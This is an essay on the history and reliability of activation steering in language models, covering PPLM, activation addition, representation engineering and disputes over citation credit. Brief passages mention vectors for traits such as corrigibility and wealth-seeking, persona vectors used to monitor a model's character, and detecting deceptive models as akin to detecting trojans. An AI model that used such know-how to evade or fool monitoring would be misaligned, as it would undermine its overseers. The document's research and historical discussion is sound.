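Contrastive vectors have other weaknesses. Hao et al. (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, found them reliable only on inputs like those used to make them. More data helped little after about 80 examples, and adversarial inputs could reverse the steered behaviour. The vectors also raised perplexity, though less in larger models. This rise is unsurprising, since Liu and colleagues had already found in 2021 that perplexity rose steeply under PPLM.

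### Control against quality in free text

Most of the evidence on reliability comes from multiple-choice questions, where a model can't write a long answer. This evidence can be misleading. For example, the refusal vector that Panickssery and colleagues built worked on multiple-choice questions but not on open-ended ones.

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested steering on summaries of chat dialogues, news articles and scientific papers. They built difference-in-means vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity from 100 pairs of texts each, and tried them on thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Topic, sentiment and readability all responded to steering. At strengths above about 2, quality fell sharply, in two stages. The models first invented facts that suited the attribute, more often for sentiment than for readability. At higher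 strengths, they kept repeating words associated with the attribute.

PPLM's potato sample, which keeps repeating "experiment", also shows the second stage. The first stage is harder to find in the 2019 results, partly because of the task. When GPT-2 continued an opening such as "The issue focused", it had no source text to get wrong. Readers can check a summary against its source, so they can tell when steering has changed the facts along with the tone. This matters for anyone hoping to use steering in a product, because a fluent, cheerful and false summary would pass a perplexity check.

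Toxicity was a special case. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the output stayed non-toxic until the steering strength reached 2, after which it often collapsed into loops of abusive keywords. Braun and colleagues think that safety training suppressed toxicity until the vector pushed the activations far outside their normal range. GPT-2 had no such training, so PPLM's users didn't have this problem. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3, steering towards toxicity also made the summaries more negative, but steering towards negative sentiment didn't make them more toxic.

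Steering compared better with prompting here than it had in AxBench. On news articles, the smallest Llama had an average sentiment score of −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 when the prompt asked for optimism. A steering vector gave 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. For larger models, steering and prompting gave about equal control. These results are compatible with AxBench's because its harmonic mean penalises damage to the text, while these figures measure only the attribute. Prompting barely affected the quality of the summaries. Combining steering and prompting again worked best. With a suitable prompt, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needed a strength of only 0.5 to reach sentiment scores of about 0.5 in either direction, while steering alone needed roughly 1.5.

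Standards for human evaluation have slipped since 2019. Dathathri and colleagues relied mainly on human annotators, while the later studies rely mostly on classifiers, perplexity and other language models. Automatic scoring makes it possible to test 500 concepts or thirteen models, which would be too expensive with human annotators, but a judge model with the same weaknesses as the steered model may miss what a human reader would notice.

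### Vectors that detect a concept but suppress it

Braun and colleagues linked reversals to vectors that separate the examples badly. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* that using only the vectors that separate them well isn't safe either.

One experiment computed difference-in-means vectors for individual attention heads in three recent models, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Olmo 3, and for five concepts: truthfulness, refusal, corrigibility, wealth-seeking and myopia (a preference for short-term gains). It measured detection as the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for a useless one. In Qwen, one vector for wealth-seeking had a value of 0.97, yet adding it made the model less inclined to seek wealth, and subtracting it made the model more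 inclined to. The effect grew steadily as more of the vector was added or subtracted.

Torop and colleagues found such inverted vectors for every combination of model and concept. They looked for the three clearest cases in each, so their 45 examples don't show how common the problem is. The anti-steerable inputs reported in 2024 were a minority for vectors that worked on average, whereas an inverted vector has the opposite of its intended effect on average. Contrary to the usual reasoning, its accuracy as a detector doesn't reveal this.

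To find inverted vectors without generating text, Torop and colleagues looked at later attention heads that also detect the concept. Adding an ordinary vector moved those heads' activations towards the concept, while adding an inverted one moved them away from it, as if the concept were absent. The sign of this response correctly classified 82% of the 90 vectors they had selected, half inverted and half ordinary.

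They then applied the check to inference-time intervention, where any chosen head with an inverted vector works against the others. Reversing the sign for the suspect heads improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. All three failures were on Qwen. These widespread gains suggest that inverted vectors are common enough among the best detectors to affect the results.

Part of this result was already known. Amnesic probing showed in 2021 that how well a concept can be detected may not match how much it influences the model's output. In AxBench, probe weights and difference in means detected concepts almost equally well, both at about 0.94 on the scale that Torop and colleagues use, but probe weights came last at steering. The new finding is that steering with a good detector can reliably have the reverse of the intended effect. PPLM avoids this problem, at least for small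 steps, because it accounts for how the later layers will respond by using a backward pass, which the methods of 2023 dropped.

The finding complicates the safety programme of Zou and colleagues, who wanted to use the same vector to read a concept and to control it. An honesty vector could pass every test as a lie detector and still make a model less honest when added, and only a separate test of its effect would reveal this.

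### Steering in 2025 and 2026

People still use steering vectors despite this. Torop and colleagues describe them as widely used in practice and central to interpretability research, and cite applications to audio generation and models of proteins. For ordinary control of style and topic, prompting usually works better now. Steering has more distinctive uses inside AI companies, where researchers have full access to activations and want to know why a model behaves as it does.

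*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic researchers and outside colleagues, starts from a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. A language model writes contrasting instructions for the trait, and the vector is the difference in mean activations between the two conditions. The researchers use it to watch for shifts in a model's character and to pick out training data likely to cause them. They also add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, a use with no counterpart in PPLM. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights.

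*The Assistant Axis*, from early 2026 and with some of the same authors, looks for the direction that separates a chatbot's usual helpful character from the other characters it can play. It keeps activations within a normal range along that direction, changing them only when they drift outside it. Some other recent defences likewise change a token's activations only if a linear classifier puts them on the wrong side of a boundary, which harms the model's general abilities less than changing the activations of every token. The brake in PPLM's gradient would have had a similar but gentler effect if normalising the gradient hadn't cancelled it.

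## What the reference lists show

The reference lists of five early works on steering only partly support critics' complaint that steering researchers overlooked earlier work on controllable text generation. Three of the five cite PPLM, and four cite the 2022 paper that coined the term "steering vector". None cites CTRL or the 2019 paper in which Subramani, Bowman and Cho recovered sentences from a frozen network.

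| Work and version | PPLM | CTRL | GeDi | Subramani 2019 | Subramani 2022 | Image attribute vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner's team, May 2023 (since edited) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Turner and colleagues, August 2023 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Inference-Time Intervention*, June 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Zou and colleagues, March 2025 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
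| Panickssery and colleagues, July 2024 | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The last column covers any work that edits images by moving along a direction inside a network. The first two rows come from the same team, so PPLM's record is really two papers out of four.

Researchers often revise a paper after its first release, so its reference list can differ between versions. *Inference-Time Intervention* came out in June 2023, and its authors could have added PPLM at any point in the following year. Zou and colleagues released their paper in October 2023, and seventeen months later it still cited none of the five works on text in the table.

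The absence of CTRL is easy to defend, because it shares little with steering beyond its goal. Turner and colleagues also refer readers to the 2022 survey by Zhang and colleagues for an overview of controlled generation. The absence of the 2019 sentence-recovery paper is more surprising, because its method added a single vector to the hidden states of a frozen language model. But researchers often cite only the latest paper in a series, and four of the five works cite the 2022 paper in this series.

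### Accurate and inaccurate credit

Turner's team gave the fullest account of earlier work. In their May 2023 literature review, they described the 2022 steering vectors as the most closely related work, with results highly similar to their own. They correctly explained that PPLM uses an attribute model to change the stored keys and values, and noted that PPLM could already make a model continue a sad prompt cheerfully. They also discussed the image work of Larsen, White and Upchurch, including White's warning about unbalanced photographs.

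It isn't clear how much of this was in the review when it was first posted, because the team updated it later. One member told a reader that they had found two papers, from 2022 and 2023, that steer language models by adding activation vectors. PPLM, from 2019, wasn't one of them. Either the team hadn't found it yet, or they didn't count it because it works by gradient steps on keys and values. The August preprint lists PPLM, so Turner and colleagues knew about it within about three months of announcing their method.

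The 2024 revision of the activation addition paper classifies earlier methods by how they find the change they make to the model. It puts PPLM in the same table cell as the 2022 steering vectors, under "per-query gradient-based search", which is roughly right for both. It also says that activation addition, unlike PPLM, needs no labelled data. That contrast holds for PPLM's sentiment classifier, which is trained on labelled examples, but not for its word lists, which need none.

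In one respect, *Inference-Time Intervention* gives earlier work more credit than the other four papers do. It says that the idea of perturbing activations "can be traced back to plug-and-play controllable text generation methods", and names PPLM, GeDi and Diffusion-LM. It then says that these methods need repeated forward and backward passes, which is true of PPLM but not of GeDi, which needs no backward passes. It also credits GeDi with the idea of perturbing activations, although GeDi's creators deliberately left the main model's activations alone.

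The same reference list includes the 2017 paper in which Radford and colleagues found a sentiment unit and used it to control reviews. *Inference-Time Intervention* cites that paper as the source of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages used to measure side effects, although the 2017 model was trained on Amazon reviews. Someone who only counted references would mistake this citation for credit for early work on steering.

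The "No" in the image column also needs a qualification, because *Inference-Time Intervention* does connect its difference in means to earlier work on images, though not to smile vectors. It cites a 2017 method that copies the style of one picture onto another by adjusting the mean and spread of a network's activations.

By 2024, some researchers treated PPLM as the beginning of the field. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as an early approach to activation engineering, followed by the 2022 steering vectors, inference-time intervention and activation addition. The order and some of the phrasing resemble the account by Turner and colleagues, which may be the source. The 2024 version is less accurate, though, because it lists "achieving high BLEU scores" as a goal towards which the 2022 vectors steered a model. BLEU only measured how accurately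 a vector had reproduced its sentence.

### Why a missing citation doesn't prove ignorance

The December 2023 paper by Panickssery and colleagues doesn't cite PPLM, but at least one of its authors, Alex Turner, knew about PPLM because he had co-written the August 2023 preprint, which cites it.

Panickssery and colleagues compare their method in detail with only four others, all from 2023. One of them, in-context vectors, reduces toxicity and changes style by steering attention activations in every layer. They contrast this with their own method, which steers the residual stream at a single layer. PPLM could have illustrated the same contrast, since it changed keys and values in every layer to control toxicity and sentiment. They may have preferred recent methods that readers were likely to consider as alternatives, and by the end of 2023 few people would have chosen PPLM for a new project.

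The omissions by Zou and colleagues, including PPLM, are harder to explain this way, because they had room for a long account of earlier work that goes far back. They cite word vectors and the gender bias in them, the 2017 sentiment unit, the face editing of Upchurch and colleagues, and amnesic probing. They also cite seven forum posts by Turner's team and by Panickssery about steering.

They also give a history that PPLM contradicts. After listing work that finds and edits concepts inside image generators, they say that this earlier work was mostly about vision and that "more recent work has studied representations of concepts in LLMs". But one of the vision papers in that list is from 2021, about two years after PPLM changed the activations of GPT-2 to control topic and sentiment, so work on the two kinds of model overlapped.

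Zou and colleagues could have reached PPLM by at least two short routes from papers they cite. The August 2023 preprint by Turner and colleagues includes PPLM in its reference list. They also cite three papers co-written by Jason Yosinski, a senior author of PPLM. All three are on feature visualisation, which produces images that strongly activate a chosen neuron, and PPLM grew out of that line of work. PPLM would therefore have been easy to find, though these citations don't show that anybody on the team found it.

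Whether this is rediscovery depends on what the paper claims as new. Zou and colleagues say they "identify and characterize the emerging area of representation engineering" and offer improved methods. By leaving out PPLM, they fail to acknowledge earlier work, but they don't claim to be the first to change a language model's activations.

"Representation Engineering" also makes a broader, more doubtful claim, that the Hopfieldian view, which explains cognition through patterns of activity across many neurons, "currently has no analogue in machine learning". But it cites a 1984 paper by Geoffrey Hinton on distributed representations, the idea that a network represents each thing by a pattern across many units. It also cites work on probing, which looks for information in such patterns. The claim may have meant that nobody had built a programme of transparency research around the idea, which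 is easier to defend.

### How the history gets shorter

The difference in means has several names. *Inference-Time Intervention* calls it the "mass mean shift", and Panickssery and colleagues call it the "mean difference". Wu and colleagues, who compared steering methods in AxBench, call it "difference-in-means" and cite Marks and Tegmark for its use as a steering vector. Larsen and colleagues applied the same formula to faces in 2015 and called the results "visual attribute vectors", so a search for any of the later names would probably miss their paper.

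In their related-work section, Wu and colleagues describe steering as adding fixed vectors to activations, and every work they cite for it dates from 2023 or later. In a separate paragraph, on reverse-engineering circuits, they cite Giulianelli and colleagues, who in 2018 corrected an LSTM's verbs with a gradient step on its activations. This shows how one short section frames the field, not everything Wu and colleagues knew.

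AxBench also includes a "supervised steering vector", trained by gradient descent to make the model more likely to write a set of example responses. The passage that introduces it cites no earlier work, although Subramani and colleagues had used the same objective in 2022, with a single sentence in place of the set of responses. Readers of AxBench could easily mistake optimised vectors for a variation on the 2023 methods, which they predate.

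Surveys can make such a starting point look official. Wehner and colleagues covered more than 130 papers on representation engineering, over 100 of them released within a single year. They describe activation addition and inference-time intervention as "initial work" on activation steering. They also exclude decoding-based methods, which seems reasonable for a survey of internal representations. But Liang and colleagues' survey of controllable generation had classified PPLM as a decoding-time method. Anyone who screened papers by that label would discard PPLM, although it meets Wehner and colleagues' definition, which requires a method to control intermediate representations without fully replacing them.

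PPLM would have been a useful counterexample in that survey. Wehner and colleagues list efficiency among the advantages of representation engineering and say that no method needs additional inference steps. PPLM needs many, and the contrast vector of Zou and colleagues still needed extra runs of the model for each input in 2023. Methods that need extra computation because they recompute the change for each input have been part of the field from the start, and including PPLM would have made this hard to miss.

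A survey team's search method also determines which earlier work it can find. A backward search follows the reference lists of papers the team already has, while a forward search looks for newer papers that cite them. A backward search finds PPLM in one step from the August 2023 preprint by Turner and colleagues, and in two steps from the paper by Zou and colleagues. A forward search from either paper can't find PPLM, because a paper from 2019 doesn't cite one from 2023. Searching for "activation engineering" or "representation engineering" has the same weakness, since both terms date from 2023.

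### Omissions within language research

Language researchers also overlooked or played down each other's work. Dathathri and colleagues called the 2019 sentence-recovery paper "interesting but tangential". That was reasonable, because the paper showed how to make a network reproduce a sentence the user already had, while users of their own method, PPLM, wanted new text about a topic. In hindsight the paper looks less tangential, because its method added the same vector at every step, as many steering methods now do.

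Neglect in the other direction came later, when Subramani's 2026 retrospective left out PPLM, which the 2022 paper had cited. Both lines of research were about controlling frozen language models and were published in the same field. Distance between language research and AI safety therefore can't explain these lapses, so it may not fully explain the ones in the steering papers either.

### Superposition, truth probes and activation patching

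Critics have made the same complaint about three other ideas in interpretability research. None of the three is a clean case of rediscovery.

The first is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied how this can happen in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Critics have pointed out that machine learning researchers had long studied "entangled" representations, in which one unit responds to several unrelated things, and tried to disentangle them.

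The two ideas overlap, but they aren't the same. Suppose that a network has two neurons and represents two features along directions at right angles, each at 45 degrees to the neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, so the features are entangled. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them perfectly. Now suppose that the network represents three features with the same two neurons, along directions 120 degrees apart. The dot product between any two of these directions is

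$$\cos 120^\circ=-0.5$$

If only the second feature is present, a program that reads the first will get −0.5 instead of zero. No rotation can fix this, because two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. Superposition works when features are rare enough that they seldom interfere.

*Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues, also discussed the work on disentanglement and credited an earlier study of word vectors with the idea of superposition. Its own contribution was to analyse when and how superposition happens in small networks. Zou and colleagues cite it alongside Hinton's 1984 paper as work on the distributed nature of representations, so at least some readers connected it to the older research.

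The second case is contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It trains a linear classifier on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. That is a probe, and language researchers had been training probes for years. The new part is that it needs no labels. It uses pairs of contradictory statements, $x^+$ and $x^-$, and looks for a classifier $p$ that makes this loss small:

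$$\bigl[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\bigr]^2+\min\bigl(p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\bigr)^2$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, as they should if exactly one statement is true. The second rules out assigning 0.5 to everything. The loss is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, but only 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1.

An ordinary probe learns from statements that people have labeled true or false, so a reader of the probing literature would still have had to think of using logical consistency instead of labels. The critics' case is stronger on interpretation. Work on amnesic probing had shown in 2021 that a model may not use the information a probe can read. Anyone familiar with probing would have asked at once whether the model uses the directions that contrast-consistent search finds. *Inference-Time Intervention* raises this question, noting that the directions might be "merely correlated"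 with how the model processes truth.

Activation patching, the third case, is the closest match in technique. A researcher runs a model on one input, stores some of its activations, and inserts them into a run on another input to see what changes. Interpretability researchers often credit this technique to Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Meng and colleagues added noise to the name of a subject, such as the Space Needle, so that the model no longer produced the landmark's location. They then restored the original activations at one place at a time to see which ones recovered the answer.

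Vig and colleagues had already done this in their 2020 study of gender bias in GPT-2. Meng and colleagues performed the same operation in 2022, but they used noise instead of a second meaningful sentence and asked where a model stores facts. They cited the 2020 paper and, like Vig and colleagues, described their method as a form of causal mediation analysis. Wu and colleagues also cite both papers, in date order. Later readers remembered the more famous 2022 application and did not credit the earlier one.

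PPLM has been treated more like this case than like the other two. Most of its closest successors in steering cited it, but later papers and surveys took 2023 as the starting point. An important difference is that Meng and colleagues reused an operation from 2020, whereas activation addition replaced PPLM's gradient search with a subtraction. Activation addition deserves credit for that change, but not for the whole idea of steering through activations.

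### Larger studies of citation and collaboration

A few reference lists can't show how common such omissions are. Larger studies exist, but none directly measures whether alignment researchers cite language research.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language conferences. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were either within AI safety or within AI ethics, and that about 5% of the papers accounted for most of the links between the two fields. The study doesn't cover the links between safety and controllable text generation, so it can't show whether those two fields were isolated from each other. It also measures only co-authorship, and researchers can read and cite each other's work without collaborating.

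The 83.1% also needs a baseline. If two camps were equally large and people chose co-authors at random, half of all collaborations would be within a camp. If one camp had 80% of the researchers, the share would be

$$0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$$

The separation that remains after allowing for size could therefore be much smaller than the headline figure suggests.

Other studies have asked whether NLP researchers forget old work. *On Forgetting to Cite Older Papers* (Bollmann and Elliott, 2020) examined papers from selected conferences between 2010 and 2019. It found that researchers increasingly cited recent work, although the rate at which they cited papers more than 15 years old stayed fairly stable. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 70,000 NLP papers. About 62% of the works they cited were from the preceding five years, and about 17% were more than ten years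 old. The typical age of a cited paper rose until 2014 and then fell.

Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, found the same trend across AI, where the average age of cited work fell from over 12 years in 2013 to under 7 in 2022. They attribute this to how quickly these fields move rather than to a bad habit among language researchers. When most papers on a subject are new, most citations will be to new papers, even if everybody reads the old ones.

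This kind of forgetting doesn't fit the steering papers well. PPLM was less than four years old when Zou and colleagues released their paper, and most citations go to work from the previous five years. Zou and colleagues cited Mikolov's word vectors, which were ten years old, and Hinton's paper, which was nearly forty.

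## What researchers said about novelty and credit, and why earlier work was missed

Reference lists can't show what the researchers of 2023 knew or how new they thought their work was, but some of them argued about this publicly at the time, in the comments under the forum post that announced activation addition. Even the commenters who complained about missing references didn't mention PPLM.

### The argument under the GPT-2-XL post

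Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, called the May 2023 post "the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment I've seen". Kwa added that it lowered their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by about 1%.

An account named Dan H then asked whether posts like this could have fuller sections on related work. The account's profile links to the Center for AI Safety's newsletters, so this was almost certainly Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director and, five months later, the senior author of "Representation Engineering". He had spent many minutes looking for a mention of a December 2022 paper on task arithmetic by Gabriel Ilharco, Ludwig Schmidt and others, and had found one sentence in a footnote. Ilharco and his colleagues had fine-tuned a model on a task, subtracted the old weights from the new ones, and used the difference to strengthen or weaken the model's ability at that task.

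Oliver Habryka, a moderator of the forum, replied that the post already discussed about ten works. Another reader traced the confusion to odd formatting, which made the literature review seem to stop after the first two papers when it went on to word vectors and image editing. Hendrycks accepted the correction but still asked how well alignment researchers could notice progress outside their own forum if people with no special interest in existential risk had already published a similar idea.

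One participant replied that task arithmetic needs many backward passes over a lot of data, while activation addition needs only forward passes on a couple of prompts. Hendrycks asked whether the method that needed less compute also performed worse, and another participant agreed that it would be sensible to compare the two directly, for example on toxicity. Habryka objected that one of Hendrycks's own recent papers had described its related work just as briefly.

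The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, posting as jsteinhardt, then took Hendrycks's side. He couldn't tell whether the post was basically the same as the task arithmetic paper and assumed that it was. Alex Turner replied that the two were very different, since the paper changes weights and the post changes activations, and that the review cited 14 papers. Turner had written the review with an earlier complaint of Steinhardt's in mind. Steinhardt had said he skipped most forum posts about AI because, when a post looked familiar and cited nothing, he couldn't tell whether its author had something new to say, was explaining a known idea better, or was "reinventing the wheel".

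Steinhardt then spent about an hour on a longer answer. He thought the closest earlier work was on activation vectors in image models. He also linked to the 2022 survey of controllable text generation by Zhang and colleagues. He wrote that he "would be surprised if no one looked at modifying activations" in that field, but said he didn't know for sure. He concluded that Turner's team had "adapted some well-explored ideas" and objected to their calling activation additions a new way of interacting with language models.

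His guess was right, since PPLM had changed GPT-2's activations in December 2019. PPLM was also a closer precedent than the paper Hendrycks had been looking for, which was only five months old and changed weights. Turner thanked Steinhardt and said the comment would probably improve the coming paper. Turner and colleagues cited PPLM in that paper in August, so the comment may have led them to it.

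The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. Turner's team had said they were the first to steer a language model with added vectors found without optimisation, and nobody in the exchange produced a counterexample. Steinhardt worried that the post might lead readers such as Kwa to think the whole approach was new.

### Averaging as one step of training

Steinhardt also wrote that simple averaging is "more or less the same as one step of gradient descent". For a logistic probe this is exactly true. Suppose that training starts with all weights at zero, so that the probe gives every example a probability of 0.5. With equal numbers of examples with and without the attribute, one step at learning rate $\eta$ gives

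$$w=\frac{\eta}{4}\,(\mu_+-\mu_-)$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations of the two groups. These weights point along the difference in means.

But people usually train a probe for more than one step. Further steps can turn $w$ away from this direction, and in the 2023 experiments the fully trained probes steered much worse than the difference in means. The methods are closely related, as Steinhardt said, but someone who knew only about trained probes could easily have concluded that steering barely works.

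### Belinkov's complaint and the replies

In October 2023, Hendrycks's own team faced a similar complaint. Yonatan Belinkov, a professor at the Technion and a founder of BlackboxNLP, the main workshop on interpreting language models, welcomed the new paper by Zou and colleagues as important work but complained that they had neglected much of the relevant research of the previous five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) quote this remark among several like it in *Mechanistic?*, their history of the field. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

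Belinkov may not have had PPLM in mind. He had co-written the 2018 study that changed translations by adjusting single neurons, and much of his work was on probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe say his complaint covered direct precedents and improved baselines. Zou and colleagues had cited some earlier probing work, including amnesic probing, so it is fairer to criticise how they used the literature than to say they ignored all of it.

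Andy Zou, the paper's lead author, came closest to replying publicly in a separate forum discussion about whether representation engineering was just probing under another name. Zou agreed that probes were one technique for representation reading. But the team's own procedure, LAT, often needed no labels, and Zou said that ordinary probes often generalised poorly and were ineffective for controlling a model. The other researcher was unconvinced. A detector used for monitoring only has to be accurate, and LAT was less accurate than ordinary probes on familiar kinds of data. For control, the difference in means beat LAT in the paper's own tests. An ordinary probe also learns the difference in means if large weights are penalised strongly enough, because the penalty keeps the weights near zero, where the one-step formula above holds.

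Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, made a similar argument in *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*, a response to Alexander's enthusiastic essay. Greenblatt thought the natural comparison was with linear probes, an "extremely well known" technique, and that the paper hadn't shown much added value over them for reading a model's "mind". He still found the paper useful for its framing and for combining reading and control in one method. He didn't know whether anyone had previously used a difference in means for both. White had used one in 2016 to detect and control smiles, but only in pictures of faces.

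Hendrycks, Steinhardt and Greenblatt all worked on AI safety themselves, so the dispute over credit wasn't simply one between alignment researchers and outsiders.

### Separate communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe blame much of the friction on a historical accident. Language researchers had been studying the insides of their models since about 2016, held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and had their own track at the main ACL conference by 2020. Mechanistic interpretability began separately, in computer vision. Chris Olah coined the term in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classifier. This approach was new in vision, but when its practitioners turned to language models in 2021, they entered a field where others already had similar goals and methods.

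Many of the newcomers also came from outside language research, or outside machine learning altogether, and had joined because they feared that AI could cause a catastrophe. MATS, a training programme for alignment research, became a common way in. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their work on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing it, in case it helped others to build dangerous systems. Many language researchers therefore didn't know this community existed.

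People who joined through these routes often learned only recent history. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of language models in 2021 or 2022, after PPLM. The forum post *An Introduction to Representation Engineering* credits Turner and colleagues as the first to extract concept vectors from a language model's activations and steer with them. That claim is defensible if "extract" excludes finding vectors by gradient descent. But the post's examples of earlier steering vectors, which made a model output an exact sentence or edited a fact it had learned, do not include the 2022 sentiment experiment.

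This history explains much of why alignment researchers overlooked language research, but less of why they neglected PPLM. Dathathri and colleagues presented PPLM at ICLR, a leading general machine learning conference, and users could run it from Hugging Face's popular library. Zou and colleagues also had experience in machine learning, since their team included professors at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford.

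Saphra and Wiegreffe discuss steering vectors and trace them back to arithmetic with word vectors, but they don't cite PPLM. The omission is reasonable, since their subject was interpretability and the PPLM paper presented its method as a way to generate text. Still, it shows that experts in language research could miss PPLM even when writing about forgotten precedents.

### Starting projects before reading

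Stephen Casper of MIT had warned about insularity in February 2023, three months before the GPT-2-XL post. Casper had often heard people in AI safety interpretability advise junior researchers to dive into projects and not worry much about the literature. This advice has merit, because people learn research by doing it and a beginner can spend months reading about methods that don't work. Casper agreed that nothing replaces project experience, but thought a community that neglected outside work would repeat it under new names.

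Casper gave two examples besides superposition and contrast-consistent search. Explaining a network as an algorithm requires coming up with a program that does what the network does. Computer scientists have long tried to automate this kind of task, called program synthesis, and their methods scale badly. Casper took this as a warning that circuit research would stay limited to small problems. He also argued that detecting a deceptive model is almost the same technical problem as detecting a trojan, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data.

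Readers disagreed about how strong these examples were. One thought interpretability might need program synthesis, but found this far from obvious and considered "reinventing" much too strong a word. The same reader noted that solving toy problems has often led to theories that work on real ones. Another argued that deception, unlike a trojan, may not make a model behave very differently when a trigger appears. Others supported Casper. One pointed to work on causal abstraction by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts, which seemed close to a method that alignment researchers had recently developed for testing explanations of a network. Another, who had seen the same problem in causality research, thought people were unlikely to find something new while ignoring hundreds of others working on the same question.

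Casper's evidence about the advice is anecdotal, and the steering papers don't fit his account neatly. Turner's team had written a review of 14 papers, and Zou and colleagues had cited work going back to the 1980s, but both teams had read mostly outside controllable text generation. The advice may affect when researchers read more than how much they read. A team that reviews the literature after finishing its experiments is likely to look for papers that resemble what it has built, and to search using its own terminology.

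### New names for old methods

The full title of the PPLM paper calls the method "A Simple Approach to Controlled Text Generation" and mentions neither activations nor steering, so someone searching in 2023 for earlier work on "activation engineering" would have had no reason to open it. Dan H later explained that the "representation" in "representation engineering" was meant to cover weights as well as activations, because some of the best methods, including LoRRA, change the weights. But other researchers use "activation" and "representation" as synonyms, so they could easily miss the distinction.

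Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, had this problem when they searched for papers on mechanistic interpretability. In the Web of Science, a search for that term together with "machine learning" found only 23 publications for 2024, while "interpretable machine learning" found 960. A narrower subject should have fewer papers, but they also noticed that many researchers in the area didn't use the term. Much of the work was on blogs and forums, which research databases don't list. A language researcher who searched the usual databases would therefore have missed a lot of alignment research too.

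Different names can't have made the earlier work impossible to find, though. Steinhardt identified the right field and linked to a survey of it in about an hour, using the ordinary phrase "controllable generation", although he first had to suspect that such work existed.

### Coming from computer vision

Turner's team had made their first steering vectors for a network that processed pictures of mazes. When they wrote up their language results, they began the related work section with image generators. Zou and colleagues likewise described the earlier work on editing concepts as mostly about vision. Even Steinhardt, who was arguing that the idea was old, thought of image models first.

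This explains the pattern of citations well. Larsen, White and Upchurch had produced vectors by subtracting averages, so anyone who knew their work would recognise activation addition as the same idea in a new setting. PPLM's gradient steps look less like activation addition. PPLM also grew out of image research, so an interest in vision could have led the researchers of 2023 to it, but they evidently found better-known precedents to cite.

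### Obsolescence and different aims

By 2023, anyone who wanted a cheerful reply could ask a chatbot for one, so hardly any users still needed PPLM for this, and it was slow. Turner's team presented activation engineering as a complement to prompting and fine-tuning. A reader who had only those two options in mind would naturally think of steering as a new, third kind of control, even though PPLM and GeDi also fit neither category.

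One argument for obsolescence as the explanation is that it would have affected language researchers as much as anyone else. But it explains why people stopped using PPLM better than why they stopped citing it. Subramani and colleagues cited PPLM in 2022, two years after GPT-3 was released, and researchers were still writing surveys of controllable generation in 2024.

People also wanted different things from the technique. Kwa praised the May 2023 post as a step towards "getting AI systems to behave in ways we choose", and explained that this didn't mean making them friendly or profitable. Kwa compared it with other alignment proposals, such as training on human feedback and having AIs debate each other, but didn't mention earlier ways of controlling text. Turner was unsure how much activation additions would achieve, from "superficial stylistic edits" at worst to letting people switch a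 model's priorities on and off at best. PPLM was built to control tone and topic, which is close to making stylistic edits. An alignment researcher who hoped to change a model's priorities had little reason to read about that, although the arithmetic is the same for either purpose.

Differences in purpose also explain the lapses within language research, where people seem to have remembered papers by what they were for. Dathathri and colleagues wanted to generate new text, so they called sentence recovery "tangential". Subramani's 2026 retrospective follows the search for a general-purpose decoder, in which PPLM had no part. Saphra and Wiegreffe were writing about interpretability, while PPLM was for generating text on a chosen topic.

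Of these explanations, purpose covers the most cases, followed by obsolescence. Separate venues and advice against reading may have made alignment researchers more likely to miss earlier work, but they can't explain why language researchers passed over a well-known paper from their own field. However, the evidence that purpose played a role is mostly circumstantial. Apart from the remark about "tangential" work, hardly anyone recorded having seen an earlier paper and decided that it didn't matter.

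### Multiple discovery

Sociologists of science have long regarded repeated discovery as normal. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Robert Merton argued in 1961 that such "multiples" are the usual pattern, and that discoveries made only once are what needs explaining. When the necessary tools and knowledge are available, several people are likely to make the same discovery.

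The steering methods of 2023 fit this pattern well. Turner's team and Kenneth Li's team published similar methods within about a month of each other, apparently independently. By then, researchers could download capable models and easily record their activations, and they had plenty of evidence that concepts correspond to directions. PPLM is a different case because it found its changes to activations in another way and came out more than three years earlier. The researchers of 2023 could have read about it before they began.

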